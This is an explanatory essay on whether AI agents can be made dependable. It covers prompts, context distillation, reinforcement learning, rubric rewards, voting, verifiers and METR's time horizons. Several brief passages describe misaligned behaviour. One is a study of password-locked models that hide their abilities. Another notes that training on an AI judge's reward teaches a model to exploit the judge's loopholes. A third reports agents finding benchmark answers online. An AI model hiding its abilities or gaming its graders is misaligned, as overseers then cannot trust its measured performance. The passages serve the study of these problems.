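A five-point gain on one test and a twenty-point gain on another are hard to compare. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring each technique by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used for training to get the same improvement without the technique. Suppose a better prompt raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and a model trained with five times as much computing power scores 60% with the plain prompt. The better prompt then has a compute-equivalent gain of five. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, including prompting methods and harnesses, had a gain of more than five.

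The unit shows well that changes requiring little compute can substitute for ones requiring a great deal. But its numbers are unreliable where extra training barely improves a score, because even a small gain from a prompt will look enormous. It also uses average scores, so it doesn't show whether a technique makes a model more consistent.

In a simpler comparison of the same kind, SkillsBench found that MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time with skills (folders of instructions), while the newer MiniMax M3 passed 29.7% without them. On these tasks, giving the older model skills helped more than upgrading to the newer one.

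In the same data, the stronger of the fifteen models that used the OpenHands harness benefited less from skills on average. The four that passed more than 40% of the time without skills gained an average of 10.6 points, and the other eleven gained 17.6. This is partly because stronger models have fewer failures to fix, but skills also removed a smaller share of their failures, about 20% compared with 25% for the others. Gains didn't consistently shrink as models got stronger, however. The weakest model gained the least, perhaps because it couldn't follow the instructions, and GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points despite having the best score without skills.

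Comparing a model with its successor gives mixed results too. Skills added 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for Opus 4.8, but 16.8 for MiniMax M2.7 and 23.3 for M3. On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between the two harnesses narrowed from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The score in the better harness was already at the ceiling, so any improvement in the weaker one had to narrow the gap. OpenAI's settings removed nearly all the failures for both models.

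How much prompts and harnesses matter as models improve probably depends on what they do. Instructions to look at the finished slides should become unnecessary once developers train models to do it by default. Instructions that supply a fact, such as that this bank values companies by the median, will remain necessary however good the model is, unless it can find the fact somewhere else. A harness that deletes the model's notes after every move will hurt even a very capable model.

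## Can training or repeated checking make occasional success dependable?

Prompts and harnesses leave the trained network as it is, but a developer can train it further so that good runs become more common. A user can also run the same model several times and keep an answer that passes some check. Training is a large one-off expense, while checking adds a cost to every task. Both are much easier when a program can check whether an answer is right, which it can rarely do for a contract or a strategy memo.

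### Training a prompt into the model

If a long prompt makes a model behave well, a developer can train the model to behave the same way without it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this method, called *context distillation*. It trains the model to write what it would have written after reading the prompt. Training on the text of the prompt would not work, because the model would learn to write things that resemble the prompt.

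In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), one model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it gets detailed instructions and reasons step by step before answering. As the student, it gets a minimal prompt and learns to give the teacher's final answer directly. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student practise on its own writing instead:

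1. The student gets a request without the long prompt and writes a response.
2. The teacher, which can be a frozen copy of the same model, reads the long prompt, the request and the student's response.
3. At each point in the response, the training software compares the probabilities that teacher and student assign to the next token.
4. It adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that make up the network) to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

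They tried this on small models, with existing prompts for medical exam questions and for safety classification, which includes recognising hate speech:

| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | After training, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |

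In every row, the trained model did better without the prompt than the original did with it. The method favours the teacher's most probable tokens, so the student may have learned the teacher's usual behaviour without its occasional errors.

Ye and colleagues also tested something close to learning from practice, which Dwarkesh Patel complained that models lack. A small model wrote notes on lessons from games it had played, and the researchers chose the most useful notes and trained them into the model. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, its success rate rose from 6.3% to 31.4% with the notes in its prompt and to 38.3% after training, though it still failed most of its games. Its ability to follow unrelated instructions barely changed.

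With context distillation, a developer still has to find a prompt that works, but only once. Afterwards, users get the benefit without having to supply the prompt. The method is better for training a model how to respond than for teaching it facts that change, because a firm can edit a prompt in a minute but would have to retrain the model to update a fact it had learned this way.

### Rewarding the runs that succeed

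*Reinforcement learning* doesn't need a good prompt to copy, only a way to score results. A common version, called GRPO, works like this on problems with known answers:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, often eight.
2. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, it runs tests.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
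4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts become less probable.
5. It repeats this with many other problems.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is less than 1%.

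This kind of training is therefore best suited to tasks that a model already does sometimes. For GPT-5.2, those were 29% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, though training may not make all of them dependable. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model, and neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after training.

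### Old abilities made dependable, or new ones?

Much of the argument about this training starts from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when the models had tens or hundreds of attempts, the original ones caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, one original model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

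A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning. They looked at 25 school problems that an original model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning behind it.

Training increased the number of problems that a model solved nearly every time and reduced the number it solved only occasionally. That is what someone delegating work wants, but training also increased the number that the model never solved, including some it had previously solved occasionally. Much of the original model's potential also remained unused. Across six training methods, the share of problems that the trained models solved on a single try (pass@1) was still more than 40 points below the share that the original model solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256).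 Some of that gap is luck that no training could make dependable, but probably not all of it.

The pattern also appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3 14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute what the pattern means. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. A fall in pass@256 could therefore hide new abilities. In their experiment, the trained model solved some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

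They also found that training went on too long. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. A model can still learn from failed attempts if the method penalises wrong answers directly instead of comparing them with other attempts at the same problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another remedy, in which a teacher helps with a few problems at the edge of the model's ability so that some attempts succeed.

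Agents that use tools may differ from models that only reason. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on questions that need searches, including some where the second search depends on the result of the first. On 100 new questions with dependent searches, the model solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, up from 77 before training. It gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. Its success rate on a single attempt hardly changed, so even if the gain is real, this training widened what the agent could do without making it more dependable. Training the model instead to imitate expert solutions to the same practice questions reduced the number it solved to 73.

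The source of the gain in pass@1 matters more to someone who wants one good result. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they were trained from and split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within a length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts.

Under tight length limits, finishing more answers accounted for 82% of the change, and the original models closed most of that gap when they were allowed to write more. Where the original models already had enough room, the main gain came from being right more often. On physics problems, accuracy rose in all 16 such cases, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The comparable gain was about 8 points on competition mathematics, the subject these models had practised. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points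 on any of the four test sets.

Yang also used a language model to find the step that led the trained model to the right answer where the original model went wrong. In a random sample of problems, the language model identified 26 such steps, all of which the original model had written in other attempts. For 17 of them, the original model's wrong attempts stated the step but did not follow it through.

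Sometimes most of the gain from training comes from changing a few words in a model's answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose single-attempt success rate (pass@1) on competition mathematics rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%, but the researchers knew to use that word only because they had already trained a model.

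These experiments used small open models with up to 32 billion weights, so they don't settle what the far larger training runs at leading companies can achieve. For the models tested, there is better evidence that training makes existing abilities more dependable than that it adds new ones. This helps a customer who gets only one result, but a programmer who can test a hundred attempts automatically may be better off with the original model.

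### Training for longer and less familiar work

A professional task usually combines several skills, and practising them separately may not be enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. Training brought no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

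Training on combined problems helped more. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. Training on whole audits would presumably make a model's audits more dependable than training on isolated calculations would.

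Training can also target robustness. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) describes giving a model the same task with two versions of its tools, for example with different labels, and penalising it for choosing different actions. The penalty is separate from the reward for correct work, because otherwise a model could be rewarded for making the same mistake both times.

### A single training example

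*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides striking evidence that training can bring out an existing ability. The researchers trained a small mathematics model repeatedly on one problem, and its score on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

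The problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The original model could usually do every step except the last, which is to take the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70. It wrote 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts. The answer key had 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer and still doubled the model's score on other problems. That improvement can't have come from teaching the model much mathematics.

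Some of the improvement came from correcting the format of answers, as did much of the gain from the full set of problems. Rewarding the model only for more varied output, regardless of correctness, raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points. The model started at 36% partly because of its formatting, so it had unusually easy gains available. A model that developers have already polished probably has fewer.

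Training on one example also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues had the model attempt the problem 1,024 times at each training step, for well over a thousand steps. Eventually its reasoning on that problem became multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, although its answers to other problems remained readable and accurate.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid models' abilities to see whether training could recover them. They trained the models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations, sometimes just one, was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too, if the model's weak answers were good enough to learn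 from. But the researchers knew the ability was there because they had put it there, while a developer whose model keeps failing at contracts can't be sure the ability exists.

### Work that no program can mark

All of this training depends on a trustworthy score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the usual method needs a verifiable right answer, so it has mostly been used for mathematics and programming. For other work, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to turn a rubric into a reward. Developers give each criterion a weight, have a judge decide which criteria an answer meets, and combine the results into a score. A mathematics problem with one right answer is the special case in which the rubric has a single criterion.

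Partial credit also gives the model more to learn from. Suppose a legal memo has twenty criteria and the model meets each one 80% of the time, independently. It will meet all twenty in only about 1% of attempts. If the reward is all or nothing, about 90% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, so the model will learn nothing from them. With credit for each criterion, scores will nearly always vary within a group. Bansal, Amer and colleagues propose rewards of this kind for agents, guided by subject experts, in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026).

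*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which a mixture of checkable problems and questions graded by rubric worked better than either alone. It also describes a method that searches the web for criteria for each question. This could greatly reduce the work of writing rubrics, but the web is unlikely to contain a particular law firm's unwritten standards.

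The greatest danger is that the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An AI judge's mistakes distort the score when it marks a test, but when it supplies the reward in training, they also change the model. Random errors mostly slow training down, but if a loophole works every time, the model learns to use it more and more often. If a developer had trained a model with the old APEX-Agents judge, which rewarded scattergunning, the model would have learned to hedge dependably. Someone has to keep checking the trained model's work by means other than the judge that trained it.

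With partial credit, a memo that meets nineteen of twenty equally weighted criteria gets 95% of the reward, but it may be useless if the missing one is the liability limit. Giving essential criteria large weights helps, as do blockers like those in FrontierCode, though a strict blocker brings back some of the difficulty of rewarding only complete success.

### Taking a vote

A user who can't train the model can run it several times and take the most common answer. For a yes-or-no question and an odd number of independent runs n, the chance that the majority is right is:

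sum over all i > n/2 of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here p is the chance that one run is right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from n.

| One run right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.96% |

When a question has two possible answers, taking a majority vote over repeated attempts raises accuracy if the model is right more than half the time, but lowers it if the model is right less often than that. When there are many possible answers, voting can help even if the model is usually wrong. If a model gets a figure right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered among dozens of values, the right figure will usually get the most votes.

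The calculation is valid only if mistakes are independent across runs. Suppose that a model misreads one question in ten the same way every time and answers each of the others correctly on 89% of runs. It is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 89% of the time, and adding more votes cannot raise that above 90%.

Training can make this worse by making a model's runs more alike. Zhang and colleagues found that 16 answers from their model had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 after. Voting is therefore likely to help less with a model that has already been trained to be consistent. Using different models, or different wordings of the request, may make the answers somewhat more independent.

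Majority voting is also hard to apply to professional work, because it depends on counting matching answers. If a model is asked five times whether a lease allows subletting, the most common answer can be used, but five drafts of a lease won't match word for word. Another model could judge which drafts are the same in substance. Votes could also be taken on each decision within the lease, but someone would first have to list the decisions.

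### Choosing with a verifier

A *verifier* (a person, program or model that checks whether an answer is right) can pick out a right answer even if only one run produces it. If each run is right 40% of the time, at least one of five independent runs will be right 92% of the time. A perfect verifier would succeed that often, while a majority vote on a yes-or-no question would succeed only 32% of the time. Choosing among Codex's answers with automated tests likewise worked better than choosing by the model's own probabilities.

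Verifiers make mistakes too, and these matter most when success is rare. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good work and wrongly accepts 10% of bad work, and the user keeps running the model until something passes:

| Good runs | Accepted work that is good | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 86% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 33% | 7.0 |

When a model succeeds only 5% of the time, most of the work that passes the verifier is bad, and extra runs don't help because each one is another chance for bad work to pass. Making a rare success dependable takes a much better verifier than correcting the occasional errors of a model that is usually right.

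An AI verifier may also share the model's misunderstandings, so tests written in advance by someone who knows what the client wants protect much better against errors.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* how much voting can achieve in good conditions. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time, working alone, usually failed with more than five or six disks.

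MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and treated every move as a separate job:

1. An agent gets the rules, a strategy that works, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It doesn't see the rest of the history.
2. It writes the next move and the position that will result.
3. The software discards the answer if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because confused answers tend to have one of these faults.
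4. Other agents do the same job until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes to the next agent.

If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each agent had an error rate of one in a thousand, using a single agent per move would have essentially no chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes on each move raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Even if each agent were wrong 10% of the time, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance, using around ten votes per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a puzzle with twice as many moves needs only slightly more than twice as many votes.

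The agents' errors were not entirely independent. When the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. If the most common answer for even one move had been wrong, more voting would only have confirmed the mistake.

Professional work lacks most of the conditions that made this possible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied MAKER's strategy, so they tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could devise one. Every move had one right answer, which let the software count votes by exact match. The position of the disks also contained everything the next agent needed, while a clause in a contract may depend on a definition sixty pages earlier and a phone call last week. If the first agent on a consulting project misunderstands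 what the client wants, later agents can do every step correctly and still produce the wrong report.

Some office work does resemble the puzzle, such as extracting the expiry date from each of ten thousand leases. The work splits into small steps that often need only a page or two of context, and software can compare the short answers. Voting could make such work highly reliable quite cheaply, as long as the model isn't consistently wrong about some unusual kind of lease. Meyerson and colleagues also had agents propose and vote on how to divide a task. Early results were promising on multiplying large numbers, another task with exact answers.

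### What checking costs

Checking work sometimes takes far less time than doing it. Running a program's tests may take seconds, and an accountant can see at once whether a reconciled balance matches the bank statement. But a lawyer may have to repeat the search to confirm that a legal memo hasn't missed an important case. Omissions are hard to check for because the finished work contains no sign of them.

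GDPval's averages, 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one, give a rough idea for professional work in general. If a professional reviews the model's work and redoes every failure, the average time per task is:

109 + (1 − p) × 404 minutes

This saves time only if the model succeeds more than 27% of the time. The average time is 311 minutes at a 50% success rate and 149 minutes at 90%. Having the professional review five versions and choose the best would take 545 minutes, longer than doing the task from scratch. Repeated attempts at such work therefore make sense only if software can narrow them down before a person reviews them.

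Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% saves another 36 minutes per task if someone still reviews everything. Skipping the review would save 109 minutes, but then nobody would catch the remaining failures.

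## Does reliability improve as models become more capable?

If reliability improves with capability, people who need dependable work could wait for better models instead of using elaborate prompts and repeated checks. METR's measurements support waiting. Since 2022, the length of software tasks that the best models complete half the time has grown more than a thousandfold, and so has the length they complete 80% of the time. But researchers at Princeton tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small gains in reliability. Both results can be right, because METR measures how often models succeed, while the Princeton team tried to measure aspects of reliability that success rates don't capture.

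### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline requests in τ-bench that have sound answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

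Their overall reliability score averages consistency across runs, robustness to these changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They report rule-breaking separately because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have a high average score.

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models clearly improved at estimating their chances of success and at following the airline's rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Other aspects of reliability hardly changed. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some still had trouble when a request was reworded.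 Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes faults that the researchers later found in their own tests. The original consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five results matched. Agents could find the GAIA answers in a file or on websites that host copies of the test. They also failed every task with an Excel file because of missing software. After the team fixed these faults and added four newer models, its conclusion stayed the same. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study includes no model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

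The tracker's scores look more encouraging when the agents are grouped by accuracy instead of release date. The table compares the averages of the five most accurate agents with those of the other ten:

| Measure | Five most accurate | Other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 44% |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Same outcome on every run | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Calibration | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.67 | 0.62 |
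| Robustness to rewording | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Following the rules | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The more accurate group did better on every measure. The difference was large for calibration but very small for robustness to changes in wording and for telling successes from failures. One agent with 80% accuracy scored 0.54 on the last of these, barely better than guessing.

The study's consistency measure also makes progress look slower than it would feel to a customer. An agent that always fails a task gets full marks for consistency, so it loses points when it starts to solve the task some of the time. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one with 50% accuracy scored 0.55.

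The study has other limitations. It covers two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and uses a single harness for each. An AI judge decided which rules the agents had broken. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which they note may overstate the reliability of agents that perform best at a higher temperature.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that enough capability would make reliability redundant. They argue that two equally accurate but imperfect models can still differ in how predictable their failures are. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated, but consider this irrelevant in practice because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

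This is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but a weaker reason to doubt that waiting will help. Researchers replace easy benchmarks with hard ones, but a landlord who needs leases checked has much the same leases every year. For a fixed job like this, better models get closer to the point where the objection is correct. METR's data can help estimate how quickly they get there.

### How METR fits a time horizon

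METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and calculates a model's time horizon in four steps:

1. METR averages the times of the people who completed each task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
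4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses.

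GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a horizon of 36 seconds at 50% success and 10 seconds at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%. Sixteen hours was the most that METR's tasks could then measure properly. Both horizons grew by a factor of roughly 1,500, which is the best evidence that reliability improves with capability. Claude Mythos Preview would probably complete a four-hour task four times out of five, while GPT-3.5 had essentially no chance of completing one.

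How fast the horizons double depends on the tasks and on where the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks, public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours.

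The time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version had measured human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

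In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, argues that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR does publish figures for 80%, but Marcus is right about the higher levels. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to resemble the others because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. That is a reasonable guess, but anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended depends on its performance at the higher levels, which nobody has measured.

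The tasks also suit models better than much real work does, because they are self-contained and software can mark them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR itself describes very few of them as punishing, so an agent can usually recover from a mistake, which it can't do after emailing the wrong client. The November update included some work that is harder to mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Growth in the time horizon is therefore better evidence about debugging than about writing strategy memos.

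### A constant chance of failure

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of ruining its work in every minute's worth of a task. Its chance of getting through the task then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon H is its half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(t / H)

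A task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a 25% success rate, and one three times as long has 12.5%. To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = H × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × H

For 99% success, the same calculation gives a task length of H × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5), or about H/69. A model that completes 69-hour tasks half the time would complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time.

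If this were right, reliability would follow automatically from capability. Every horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so all of them would double together. The prediction is easy to check at 80%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, which implies about 93 minutes at 80%. The measured figure was 27 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for two earlier models, o3 and GPT-5, and they fall short too:

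| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | About 5 hours | About 4 hours |

The model overestimates the 80% horizon every time, by a little for GPT-3.5 and by more than a factor of three for Opus 4.5. The error doesn't grow steadily, since the prediction for Mythos Preview is fairly close, although METR used a later set of tasks for that model.

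Noise could explain much of the prediction error for Opus 4.5. METR's range for the model's 50% horizon was 110 to 1,268 minutes, and a true value near the low end would imply an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes. But the predictions are always too high, whereas random error should make some of them too low.

A more general explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half, and its chance of failing per minute is constant within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours, so Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the actual figure is 40 minutes. The agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80% horizon, and completes many of the easy ones even when they are long, which raises the 50% horizon.

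METR's data fit this explanation well. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length had the same failure rate, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on APEX-Agents, where it solved some tasks on every run and failed most tasks on every run.

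Errors in the human times probably add to the problem. If one contractor was slow, a 20-minute task may count as a two-hour one, and such errors flatten the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. An 80% horizon in or near that range, like those of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, is therefore unstable, because a tiny change in the success rate can move it by many minutes. The result also means that raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

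The choice of curve matters far more at a 99% success rate. For Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's curve, extended from the same model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 7 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and they differ so much that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

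In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks that benchmarks overstate both how reliable agents are and how fast they are improving. From what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of agents, Naam estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

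The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. They rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones. Taking three and six hours as typical lengths, a curve of METR's kind through each month's two points gives:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

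October's 17 minutes is very close to Naam's 16, although Naam also adjusted for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The growth also supports the argument, since the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon rose by only about a third. On these figures, agents got much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

However, the 80% figures come from extending the curve well below two hours, the length of the shortest task behind these success rates. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes instead of 17. Ord's formula gives 52 to 77 minutes from the same October rates. The check therefore shows that Naam's estimate is plausible, but these four numbers aren't enough to establish how fast the 80% horizon is growing.

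Much of the 33-fold gap may come from different ways of measuring a task's length. METR's times come from skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on fixes to METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, a task OpenAI lists at 16 minutes could take between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours on METR's scale. The gap would then be between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that the difference in measurement could be as much as tenfold but replies that the 33-fold gap is larger still.

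The remaining gap is what one would expect from METR's own findings that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Naam is therefore right that people should not read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand to an agent at work, and METR gives the same warning.

A shift towards harder tasks could explain the slow growth, but a difference in how people measure length could not, because it would affect March and October alike. Researchers delegated far more as the models improved. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, agents' daily working time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers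 were running at least four agents at once. If they were also delegating harder tasks, the agents' reliability on the March tasks rose by more than the published rates show.

OpenAI could settle this by keeping a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March and giving them to each new model. Until a company publishes results from a test like that, Naam's figures are the better guide to what agents do with the work people actually give them, and METR's to how quickly agents improve on the same tasks.

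### The price of another nine

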